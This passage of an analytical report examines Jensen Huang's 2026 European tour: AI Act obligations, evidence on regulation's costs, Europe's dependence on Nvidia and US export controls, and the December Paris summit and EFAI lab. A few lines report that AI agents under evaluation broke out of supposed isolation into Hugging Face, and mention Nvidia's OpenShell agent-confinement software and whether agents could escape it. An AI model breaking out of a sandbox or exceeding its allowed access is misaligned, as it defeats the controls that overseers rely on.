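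"There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," Huang told Merz, in the English wording Basu gives. Merz replied that there should be rules at least at the European level, or even worldwide. Huang interrupted: "Give Germany a chance. Give this industry a chance."

Taken literally, Huang's sentence about regulation is false. Macron's office estimates that Europe already uses much more computing power than it has. Europeans would go on using American and Chinese models even if no European company made any, and those models could still leak patient files or help a criminal. The sentence makes more sense as a warning about priorities. A country that writes careful rules for an industry it doesn't have may never develop that industry.

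Huang's comparison with cars doesn't help him much either. In the EU, a carmaker has to get official approval and show that the brakes and steering work before it can sell a new model. Engineers did have to invent good brakes before anyone could require them. But governments didn't wait for European carmakers to thrive before checking imported cars, and Mercedes-Benz has done well under those rules.

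The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for regulating only products. The agents were part of a company's own evaluation and no customer was using them, so a rule that covered only finished applications would not have applied.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose models, like those of OpenAI and Mistral, in a separate chapter.

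Since August 2025, that chapter has required companies that offer such models to document how they built and tested a model, tell businesses that build on it what it can do, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from most of the documentation. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

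The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

Mistral's Large 4 probably crosses that line. The company trained it on 4,000 GPUs for two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each GPU performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, the total would be

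4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵,

or twice the threshold. So the strictest part of the Act applies to Europe's leading developer as well as to its American rivals, which have far more money to spend on compliance.

The EU has already softened other parts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, which were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to move the start to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. If the hospital software firm from the earlier example also wanted its software to suggest diagnoses, the software would probably count as a medical device and as high-risk, but the firm would have until August 2028 to meet the requirements.

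Huang told Merz to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone, but the EU has postponed most of its rules on uses and begun enforcing its rules on models.

Those rules may still not cover incidents like the one in July. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption applies to the agents' break-ins. If they are right, campaigners for stricter rules can point to a specific gap, and closing it would place few burdens on a company that makes hospital software.

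### Whether rules have held Europe back

European executives have complained about the AI Act for years. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause it for two years. Companies rarely ask for more rules, but these executives know their own businesses, so their complaint deserves weight.

Better evidence comes from an older law, the EU's data protection regulation, known as GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of apps in Google's app store by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, found that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. Some of those apps may have been worthless or have misused people's data, but the study makes it hard to argue that European digital rules have no downside.

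An app is cheap to make, however, so the cost of following a new law can easily exceed what the app earns. Training a frontier model costs far more. If Mistral needed 50 full-time staff to comply with the AI Act, at €150,000 each, it would spend €7.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the €3 billion it raised in its latest funding round. That is about what the compute for training Large 4 cost, on the earlier estimate, but saving it would not let Mistral match companies that spend tens of billions.

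The timing also suggests that the AI Act was not the main cause. The EU had only about 4% of the world's recorded AI compute in July 2025, a month before the Act's first duties for model developers began. Some investors may have stayed away because they knew the law was coming. But Europe already had expensive electricity, slow grid connections and less venture capital than the United States, which would have held it back even without an AI law.

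Britain, which has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, offers a rough comparison. It has no major AI developer of its own, while France has Mistral. In London, Huang told the British that they overthought things and found reasons not to act, according to IT之家. He also said there, on 16 October, that it pained him to see Germany, once a technological leader, so far behind. If Britain and Germany have the same problem, the AI Act, which applies in Germany but not in Britain, is unlikely to be the main cause.

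Huang has a stronger case if "regulation" includes building permits. McHugh says Germany's economy is burdened by high energy prices, Chinese competition and red tape that holds up projects for years. Faster permits for power lines and data centres would help European developers more directly than repealing the rules on AI models, and people could support them without agreeing with Huang about how dangerous AI is.

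The evidence therefore suggests that rules do the most damage to small firms with cheap products. These firms would bear most of the burden if governments regulated only the uses of AI, as Huang advises. Rules on the most powerful models affect a handful of companies, which spend far less on compliance than on GPUs.

### The protest in Berlin and the environmental objection

Protesters from Greenpeace Germany interrupted Huang's Berlin keynote on 21 October about 20 minutes in. They projected the slogan "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business" at the stage and held up a banner with the same words, according to Greenpeace International's *Greenpeace disrupts NVIDIA's CEO keynote speech at NVIDIA GTC Conference* (2026).

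One protester shouted a question about Nvidia technology in Russian weapons, asking "What are you doing about that?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang Nvidia GTC keynote disrupted by Greenpeace protest*. She seems to have been referring to an August statement by Ukrainian military intelligence, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026). The agency said it had found a Jetson Orin, a small computer Nvidia sells for robots, in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. It did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying the computer.

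Huang asked security staff not to be rough and told the protesters he would talk to them later, ABC News reports. He replied courteously but didn't answer the question: "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*).

Greenpeace demanded that Nvidia invest heavily in new renewable energy and extend its 100% renewable electricity target from its own operations to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. It also demanded that Nvidia pay for independent checks on its distributors and resellers, so that its products don't end up in military equipment or contribute to human rights abuses. Benjamin Stephan, a campaigner at Greenpeace International, blamed data centres for damaging water supplies and soil and raising electricity bills, and called for binding regulation.

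A data centre's emissions depend greatly on where it is. Generating a kilowatt-hour emits very roughly 40 grams of carbon dioxide in France and 600 in Poland. A one-gigawatt site running at full power would account for about 350,000 tonnes a year in France and 5.3 million in Poland. The earlier suggestion of building in old industrial areas with large grid connections could therefore mean higher emissions, because some of the quickest sites to connect are in Poland.

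The EU limits total emissions from its power stations and makes their owners buy permits. A new data centre in Poland would push up the price of permits, and other companies would have to cut emissions, so the net increase should be much smaller than 5.3 million tonnes. If a European slowdown sent the same data centre to a country without such a limit, emissions could end up higher. Climate concerns are therefore a better reason to choose sites carefully than to keep data centres out of Europe. This reasoning doesn't apply to water and electricity bills, which affect the people who live near a site wherever it is.

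Europe's limit doesn't cover the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Most are in East Asia, in places such as Taiwan and South Korea where power stations still burn a lot of fossil fuel. Greenpeace's supply chain demand targets the resulting emissions. Its *Nvidia und der KI-Boom* (2026) says these emissions have risen sharply along with Nvidia's sales.

At the press conference the day after the protest, Huang said AI would play a crucial part in paying for future electricity generation. That is plausible, because a data centre's long-term power contract can help a new plant get a loan. But the plant could burn gas, and Greenpeace says Huang had recently called for more fossil fuels in a New York Times interview.

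### Nvidia's interest in speed

Nvidia earns more if Europe builds faster. At about $25 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the figure given earlier, a government that delays one gigawatt by a year could postpone a large part of that sum in Nvidia's sales. In *À contre-courant, Jensen Huang balaie toutes les craintes sur l'IA*, Rochefort (2026) asks whether Nvidia would have any interest in taking a different view of the risks.

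Huang has good commercial reasons to call AI safe and would probably do so whether or not it was, so his saying it is weak evidence that it is. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, either. The calculation about Europe's 5% gives the same result whoever does it, and the study of apps did not rely on Nvidia.

Huang's interest in Nvidia's sales also gives him some reason to care about safety, because a serious accident could frighten customers and bring much stricter laws, which would hurt those sales for years. But Nvidia wouldn't bear most of the harm from a cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered virus. A company in that position will tend to accept more risk than the public would, even if its chief executive is sincere.

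Nvidia also sells protection against the danger. In his keynote, Huang presented OpenShell, software that restricts what AI agents can do and blocks actions that break a company's policy. AFP notes that Nvidia opposes strict regulation and recommends that customers buy its new system for confining agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated too, so customers have reason to ask how well such a system works. OpenShell is open-source, so researchers with no stake in Nvidia can test whether capable agents can escape it.

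## The objection that the plan deepens reliance on Nvidia

On 21 October 2026, the day Nvidia presented its sovereign AI package in Berlin, Basu concluded in Axios that countries seeking independence may end up "more reliant than ever on one American company".

A week earlier, FrenchWeb had made a similar point about how Huang sells, citing his Saudi and South Korean deals. In each, he brought together local organisations that could pay for a national project. The Saudi deal combined GPUs with models, industrial software and training, while the South Korean deal was meant to support Korean models, factories and self-driving cars. Nvidia's chips, networks and software are central to both.

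The Saudi deal also needed approval from the US Commerce Department. The department didn't approve exports to HUMAIN, Nvidia's Saudi partner, until November 2025, six months after the announcement, and it capped them at the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Others in Europe share the worry. Victoratos (2026), in *Χωρίς Plan B απέναντι στην Nvidia η Ευρώπη*, relays Politico's reporting that the October tour made Europe's dependence visible. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is negotiating the EU's next chips law, told Politico that Europe had no alternative. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) had raised the objection after Huang's previous Paris appeal, citing European search engines that were promoted as alternatives to Google but relied on Microsoft's Bing, and so failed when Bing did in 2024.

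Any increase in reliance has to be measured against how much Europe already relies on Nvidia, though. A French hospital that uses ChatGPT relies on Nvidia indirectly, because OpenAI runs its models largely on Nvidia's chips. If the hospital ran Large 4 on its own GPUs, it would no longer depend on OpenAI, but it would have to deal with Nvidia directly. Huang's plan could therefore leave Europe depending on fewer American companies but more heavily on Nvidia. Whether that is an improvement depends on how hard it is to leave Nvidia and on what Washington can do through the company.

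### How customers get locked in

Nvidia has held more than 80 to 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs for years, and some estimates for 2026 put its share above 90%, according to *Nvidia’s Investment Boom*, a study by the Dutch research group SOMO. That market excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which aren't GPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute is lower. Nvidia said in June 2026 that it supplies infrastructure for over 90% of Europe's AI factories, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing's *欧洲也想摆脱英伟达* (2026). That figure seems to count sites rather than chips.

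A dominant supplier locks in its customers only if switching is too difficult or expensive for them to leave. The usual explanation for lock-in at Nvidia is CUDA, the company's system for programming its GPUs.

Multiplying two large tables of numbers on a GPU requires a small program called a kernel, which splits the work among thousands of processing units and gets each number to the right unit at the right time. Developers can write kernels in Nvidia's CUDA for free, but the code doesn't run directly on other companies' GPUs. SOMO notes that France's competition authority has named the industry's dependence on CUDA as a risk.

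Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch, which picks ready-made kernels for the chip it runs on, so they never write their own. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, supplies kernels for its chips, so the hospital software firm from the earlier example could probably move an open model to AMD's GPUs after a few weeks of testing. Switching is harder for a company that trains large models, because its engineers write custom kernels to get more work out of each GPU.

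If such a company needed 20 engineers for a year to rewrite and tune its code, at €150,000 each, the work would cost €3 million, or about $3.5 million. Mistral reportedly borrowed $830 million to buy just over 13,000 Nvidia chips, or just under $64,000 per chip. At that price, 4,000 GPUs cost about $255 million, and the rewriting would add 1.4% to that. For a robotics start-up with 200 GPUs and equally specialised code, it would add 27%.

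The biggest buyers could afford to leave Nvidia, and the smallest can often use ready-made software. The companies in between would find it hardest to switch, and they probably include several of the start-ups in which Nvidia has just invested. Big buyers also have a reason to stay, because switching could delay their work. A developer that spends six months fixing errors on unfamiliar chips releases its next model six months late.

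AI agents that write code should make it easier to switch away from Nvidia. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said that AI programming hadn't made CUDA less relevant and that the need to optimise performance had increased dependence on it, according to a summary from Fudan University. He has an obvious reason to say so, but he may be partly right, because agents improve CUDA code as well as translate it. Agents probably still make translation easier, because they can check a translated kernel by running it beside the original and comparing the results.

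Nvidia's networking equipment adds to the lock-in. In training, thousands of GPUs each process part of the data and then exchange their corrections to the weights before the next step, so a slow connection delays them all. Nvidia agreed to buy the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2019 for $6.9 billion, and networking now brings in over $31 billion a year, SOMO reports. Within a rack, Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which AMD's GPUs can't join. A data centre therefore can't easily replace a tenth of its Nvidia GPUs with AMD's and keep training one model across all of them.

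Nvidia also releases new chips every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Vera Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra planned for 2027. Older chips keep working, but newer ones do more work per watt. This matters especially in Europe, where a site that can't get a bigger grid connection can add compute only by replacing its GPUs with more efficient ones. An operator could change supplier at each replacement, but its existing code, its network and its engineers' experience all make it easier to buy from Nvidia again.

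Some possible alternatives to Nvidia now also have closer ties to it. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an American inference-chip start-up, and hired its founder and other key staff. Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, although investors had last valued the whole company at $6.9 billion. SOMO argues that such deals avoid the review a merger would face. A successful European chip start-up might get a similar offer. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the subject of Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026), extends its reach to the site where many developers publish and download open models.

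Regulators can prevent some of this reliance on Nvidia. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its planned $40 billion purchase of the British chip designer Arm after the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation and the US Federal Trade Commission sued.

### What Washington could withhold

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced chips need a licence. It can extend the requirement to more countries by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a European company can't avoid them by buying Nvidia GPUs directly from Taiwan.

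The United States has already come close to rationing chips for part of the EU. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, could import. The other ten, including France and Germany, were in the rule's favoured tier. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

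The new rule that rescinded it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close a loophole that lets customers in restricted countries use American chips remotely through data centres elsewhere. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries.

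BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760.

The rule would cover a data centre in Finland that rented more than this to Alibaba. Operators that already serve such customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

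Ordinary chip sales to a French or German company don't need a licence. But the same rule introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirement took effect only four days after BIS announced it. Buyers in those countries with an American parent company are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

That exemption complicates Huang's case. If Washington applied the same terms to Europe, Amazon could keep filling its Frankfurt data centres with chips while Mistral waited for a licence. A European company that owned its compute would then be more exposed to American chip controls than one that rented from Amazon.

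BIS could also restrict software updates, since its controls cover software and technology associated with the chips. Disabling GPUs already in Europe would be harder. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches.

On 25 August 2025 Donald Trump threatened on social media to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports to them of America's "Highly Protected Technology and Chips". He didn't name the EU, but its digital laws were an obvious target. The November 2026 rule doesn't carry out that threat against the EU.

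Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in September 2026 that a future American government might tie access to frontier models to changes in Europe's digital rules or taxes, according to 冯's *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊* (2026). His successor, Christine Lagarde, called Europe's lack of compute a bargaining chip against it, according to Stan's *Lagarde* (2026).

Cutting Europe off would also hurt the United States. Nvidia would lose sales, and BIS says the government wants the whole world to adopt American technology, so a complete embargo is unlikely. Delaying one country's licences for a few months during a trade dispute would hurt the United States much less, and it could still set a company like Mistral back by a generation of models.

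### Chips from other suppliers

Emmanuel Macron said in December that other companies supply products comparable to Nvidia's, according to trend.at's *Macron warnt vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026). Several American companies do supply such products, but European ones do not yet.

| Chip | Can it train large models? | Who designs and makes it | Effect on European reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
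| AMD Instinct | Yes | AMD (US) designs it, TSMC (Taiwan) makes it | Less on Nvidia, no less on the US |
| Google TPU | Yes, Google trains Gemini on it | Google (US) designs it with partners, TSMC makes it | Less on Nvidia, more on Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Yes, Anthropic trains models on it | Amazon (US) designs it, TSMC makes it | Less on Nvidia, more on Amazon |
| SiPearl Rhea1 | No, it is a general-purpose processor | SiPearl (France) designs it with Arm technology, TSMC makes it | Less on American processors, no less on Nvidia's GPUs |
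| Axelera Metis | No, it runs finished models | Axelera (Netherlands) designs it, an outside contractor makes it | Less on both, for small inference jobs |

AMD is the most practical alternative to Nvidia for a European organisation that wants to own its machines. LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, has about 12,000 AMD GPUs. The University of Turku and the Finnish company Silo AI used it to train Poro, a Finnish and English model with 34 billion weights. Poro is far smaller than Large 4, but it shows that Europeans can train language models without Nvidia. They still depended on an American company, AMD, which bought Silo AI in 2024.

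Google's and Amazon's chips can train the largest models, but most customers rent them from the company that designed them. For a hospital worried about control over its patients' files, renting could be worse than owning Nvidia GPUs.

SiPearl's Rhea1 is meant for general scientific work on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany that gets most of its AI computing power from about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Axelera's chips suit cameras and machines that run small models locally. The pump maker from the earlier example could use them to run some of its factory AI without Nvidia's Jetson computers, though it would probably still train its models on GPUs.

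### Why Europe might accept the dependence

American AI depends on foreign suppliers too. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Draghi accepts much of Europe's dependence. 冯 reports that he would let American companies provide most of Europe's compute from sites in Europe and keep only the most sensitive uses under European control. But American and European buyers don't face the same risk, because the US government, which answers to American voters, could order Nvidia to stop deliveries.

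ASML gives Europe some influence in return. It is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse export licences for them. That power would be hard to use because machines already in Taiwan would keep working for a while and any shortage would also hit European buyers. Washington could also retaliate by blocking parts, since ASML's light sources come from San Diego. So far, most of the pressure has come from the US, which persuaded the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China. The threat of refusing licences is a good deterrent against a total US chip embargo, but it would help little if Washington only delayed its own export licences.

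The best reply to the objection is that waiting for European chips would take too long. In September 2026, a group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager said Europe had one year to act on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). The EU's draft plan for chip manufacturing runs to 2035. By comparison, Airbus, founded in 1970, took until 2003 to deliver more planes than Boeing. Wang Dan of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Caijing that Europe has enough imported chips but is short of data centres to put them in. If Europe refused Nvidia's GPUs now, it would mostly go on renting computing power from American companies that use them.

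This is a good reason to buy Nvidia's GPUs, but it doesn't justify buying the rest of the package from Nvidia. A European data centre can use standard network equipment where it performs well enough, have its engineers write in PyTorch where they can, and regularly test its software on AMD's chips. Public buyers could go further. If the EU reserved a tenth of its $20 billion gigafactory budget for other suppliers, they would get $2 billion, as much as Huang promised in Paris. These measures would reduce performance somewhat, but they would make a later switch faster and strengthen buyers' position in negotiations with Nvidia. *The AI Storm* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CSDS, likewise recommends that Europe put its industrial strengths first while investing at every level of AI to reduce its dependence.

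But a second American supplier wouldn't protect Europe from Washington, and Europe has no supplier of its own for training large models. None of the replies answers that part of the objection. Europe also has no say in who runs Nvidia. After Huang resigned in November, O'Brien (2026), in *Why the Nvidia scandal is bad news for Europe’s AI ambitions*, credited him with fighting Washington's attempts to restrict open-source AI and asked whether Europe had lost its most powerful ally. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days after he resigned.

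## How European governments responded, from October to December 2026

European leaders were making parts of Huang's argument before he arrived in Paris in October. At the VivaTech technology fair in June 2026, Emmanuel Macron warned Europeans against becoming consumers of technology made by others, according to Lellouche's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (2026). Huang said almost the same in Berlin four months later. Like Huang, Macron also backed open source, but he wanted Europeans to prefer European technology, which Huang has no commercial reason to recommend.

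Macron's warning came just after the United States had tightened access to Anthropic's most capable models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. Lellouche also mentions a cut-off of Anthropic's Claude Fable in Europe. The episode supports Huang's case for open models, which nobody can cut off once users have downloaded them. It is also a reason to worry about relying on American chips, since the US government controls their export too.

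### October and early November

Huang met Macron at the Élysée, the French president's office, on 13 October. They discussed investment, open models and AI safety, among other things, according to FrenchWeb.

Safety came up again on 9 November, when the Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This is a different text from the "Paris call" of 2 December, which is about technology and industry. Its signatories declare a shared interest in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Huang could have signed that statement, since the signatories assume that people will build advanced AI, but campaigners for a halt would want much more.

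The German government announced an AI partnership with Nvidia in October without accepting Huang's whole argument. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had publicly disagreed with him about regulation. British state funds had already backed some of the start-ups in which Nvidia was investing. The main project of Huang's visit to Sweden, the supercomputer Sferical One, belongs to companies, not the state.

The EU's heads of state and government met in Dublin in mid-November for an informal European Council on AI, according to Macron's official diary, printed beside Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026). France and the Netherlands had already mentioned the meeting in a joint text of 2 September, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), so it wasn't a reaction to Huang. In that text, they said they wanted to "double down" on European action to develop frontier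 models and get access to them.

### Huang's resignation and Macron's warning

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the same week as the Dublin meeting, after reports about his conduct raised questions about Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. According to Trend's *Macron warnt Europäer vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026), he told a US congressional hearing on 1 December that, as far as he knew, he had not passed on any confidential information.

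The affair probably didn't delay any European project. Huang was gone for eleven days, while a large data centre takes years to plan and build. Customers' contracts are also with Nvidia, not Huang.

Macron gave the news site Politico an interview the same day. He declined to comment on the affair but called Huang's career "impressive". He also said Nvidia posed no security risk for France, according to the summary above Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026).

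But Macron also called Europe "very, very" dependent on Nvidia. He said that anyone building a data centre today needs the company, although Europe has begun to use other suppliers. He wants to "de-risk" by buying from more of them. European leaders have used that word since 2023 mainly for their policy towards China, but Macron applied it to an American company.

These statements are compatible. A security risk would mean Nvidia's products or staff might leak French secrets. Dependence means France would be in trouble if deliveries stopped, which could happen even if everyone at Nvidia were trustworthy.

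Macron's position had changed little since the summer, though his emphasis had shifted. He was already asking for a preference for European technology in June, but he still received Huang in October. He had reason to do both if he thought Europe needed Nvidia's chips in the short term and other suppliers later.

### The Paris summit of 2 December

The next day Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a summit of technology companies and political leaders, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Macron closed the summit by using Huang's metaphor of a race, saying "we can win this race and we want to win this race". Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

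They announced several joint projects:

- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build AI models that help engineers design cars, test them and simulate crashes and other safety problems.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on a new generation of low-emission aircraft.

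The French presidency, which hosted the summit, estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030 to 2035. That upper limit would be about 0.8% of the EU's output, which is large but not absurd. Hürriyet Daily News gives no cost for the projects, so it is hard to judge what the companies have committed to.

The paper does value a separate group of about 30 projects from 80 companies at more than €3 billion (roughly $3.5 billion), which exceeds the $2 billion Huang promised in Paris. If the companies spent all of it on data centres, at the $22 billion per gigawatt used earlier, they would get about 160 megawatts, or 8% of the capacity Europe should have at the end of 2026.

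Seven of the eight companies had been pressing for action since the spring, months before Huang's speech, though the speech may have added some urgency. In May their chief executives' open letter, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, called Europe's loss of competitiveness "a crisis largely of our own making". In June the seven formed a permanent lobby group (Stan, 2026, *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen*). They wanted the EU to cut rules faster, rethink its merger policy and help build European champions. BMW was the only newcomer in December.

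These companies also have ties to Nvidia. Nvidia owns part of Mistral and in October 2025 agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia. Siemens and Ericsson work with Nvidia too, and ASML benefits when Nvidia sells more chips. They want a stronger position in a market where Nvidia is often their supplier, partner or shareholder, and most would lose money if Europe broke with it.

The evening's main political text was the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). Its four parts are a shared ambition, industrial projects, conditions for success and a joint call for action. According to González's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026), the political leaders and executives in Paris described Europe's industrial strength as its main advantage. Huang had said the same about robotics at Davos and in Berlin. The large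 companies also asked for faster bureaucracy and more money for infrastructure.

### What EFAI adds

At the summit, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much compute for universities. It will publish its work as open science, and its founders hope it will keep top researchers in Europe and lead to new start-ups.

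EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, or €160 million a year. At €150,000 per person, the figure used earlier for compliance staff, the yearly amount would pay for about 1,000 people. It would pay for far fewer of the best-known AI researchers, because American companies have offered them millions of dollars a year.

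The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, for five years. One GPU running all year provides 8,760 GPU-hours, so the plan amounts to

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 GPUs

running without a break. Mistral used about 5.8 million GPU-hours to train Large 4. EFAI could therefore do the equivalent of 17 such training runs a year, if its GPUs were as good as Mistral's. Few research groups outside the big AI companies have anything like that. Buying 11,400 GPUs at the price Mistral reportedly paid, just under $64,000 each, would cost about $730 million, so the computing time is worth nearly as much as the private money.

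LUMI, the Finnish public supercomputer, has about 12,000 GPUs in total, so if the countries take EFAI's hours from machines they already have, climate scientists and other users will lose a lot of time. Buying new machines would cost extra. GPU-hours also don't show how much work gets done, because an hour on an old chip produces much less than an hour on a new one. If EFAI used the same 11,400 GPUs throughout while the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, its share of that compute in the fifth year would be about a forty-fifth of its share in the first.

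EFAI's partners include Nvidia's rival AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The countries are offering time on public machines, many of which use Nvidia's GPUs, so EFAI's researchers will probably train many of their models on Nvidia hardware despite the partnership with AMD.

Whether EFAI can matter depends on what the next advances in AI require. If they come mainly from larger training runs, a laboratory with 11,400 GPUs can't compete with a company that plans to put 550,000 in one data centre. The founders are betting instead on new ideas and on research beyond large language models, which seems more sensible for a small laboratory. But American companies can read open research too, and they have more compute to use it.

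EFAI also doesn't fully exist yet. Its founders want to set it up as a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries run a project together. The Commission has promised to speed up approval. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so his successor may have to provide the computing time he has offered.

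### Huang's call and the European plans compared

The table compares Huang's October appeal with the positions of the governments and companies behind the December summit.

| Issue | Huang | European governments and companies | Do they agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Europe badly needs new data centres (Berlin, 21 October) | Mistral and ASML will add capacity, and seven countries plan to share public GPUs with EFAI | Yes |
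| Chips | Nvidia offers chips, models and software as one package (Berlin, 21 October) | Macron wants more suppliers, and four companies will set up design centres | No |
| Open models | They cost less and serve sovereignty (Paris, 13 October) | Macron backs open source, and EFAI will practise open science | Yes |
| Regulation | Let the industry grow, then regulate uses (Berlin, 19 October) | Companies want fewer rules, while the Élysée has also published a call for AI safety | Partly |
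| Public purchasing | Governments should build their own AI, with Nvidia as supplier (throughout the tour) | Macron wants a preference for European technology | Only where no European product competes with Nvidia's |
| Capital | Nvidia will invest another $2 billion (Paris, 13 October) | EFAI has over €1 billion, and the Commission is preparing an investment fund | Yes on the need, less so on who should own the companies |

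The conflict over chips is sharpest in cars and robots. The planned design centres would work on chips that run finished AI models inside machines, as Nvidia's Jetson computers do. BMW and Airbus would therefore be designing alternatives to products Huang wants to sell them.

Large manufacturers have a realistic chance of designing their own chips. Suppose an advanced chip costs $500 million to design. BMW sells about 2.5 million cars a year, so over five years the design would cost it $40 per car, which it could easily recover if its own chip were cheaper than Nvidia's. Airbus delivers about 800 aircraft a year, so the same design would cost it $125,000 per aircraft, which gives it a good reason to share a design centre with a carmaker.

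These chips wouldn't solve the data-centre problem Macron described to Politico, though. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe must focus its investments "where the risks of dependency are the greatest". In AI, those risks are arguably greatest for the GPUs that train large models, and none of the projects Hürriyet Daily News described would produce a European GPU.

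Macron's view on the speed of AI development is closer to Huang's than to the pause campaigners'. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he called for more public and private money. But he warned companies not to replace junior employees with language models, a concern that doesn't appear in the reports of Huang's Paris speech.

### Where the proposals for European preference stand

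A European preference is a rule that gives European suppliers an advantage in public contracts. Suppose an American company offers a ministry an AI assistant for €10 million and a French company offers one for €11 million. If the rule adds 15% to non-European bids for comparison, the ministry treats the American bid as €11.5 million and chooses the French one. Taxpayers pay €1 million more, and the French company gets a large customer that may help it win others.

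Such a rule might even help Nvidia. The French company would probably run its assistant on Nvidia's GPUs, while an American competitor such as Google might have used its own chips. Nvidia would lose sales only if the rule also covered the chips that the service runs on. But a strict version of that rule would disqualify almost every European bidder, since they also rely on American chips.

The EU has been working towards a preference for European products since at least July 2024, when von der Leyen promised to change its purchasing rules so that public buyers could favour them in certain strategic sectors. In April 2025 the Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act to cover cloud services, as part of the plan to triple data-centre capacity.

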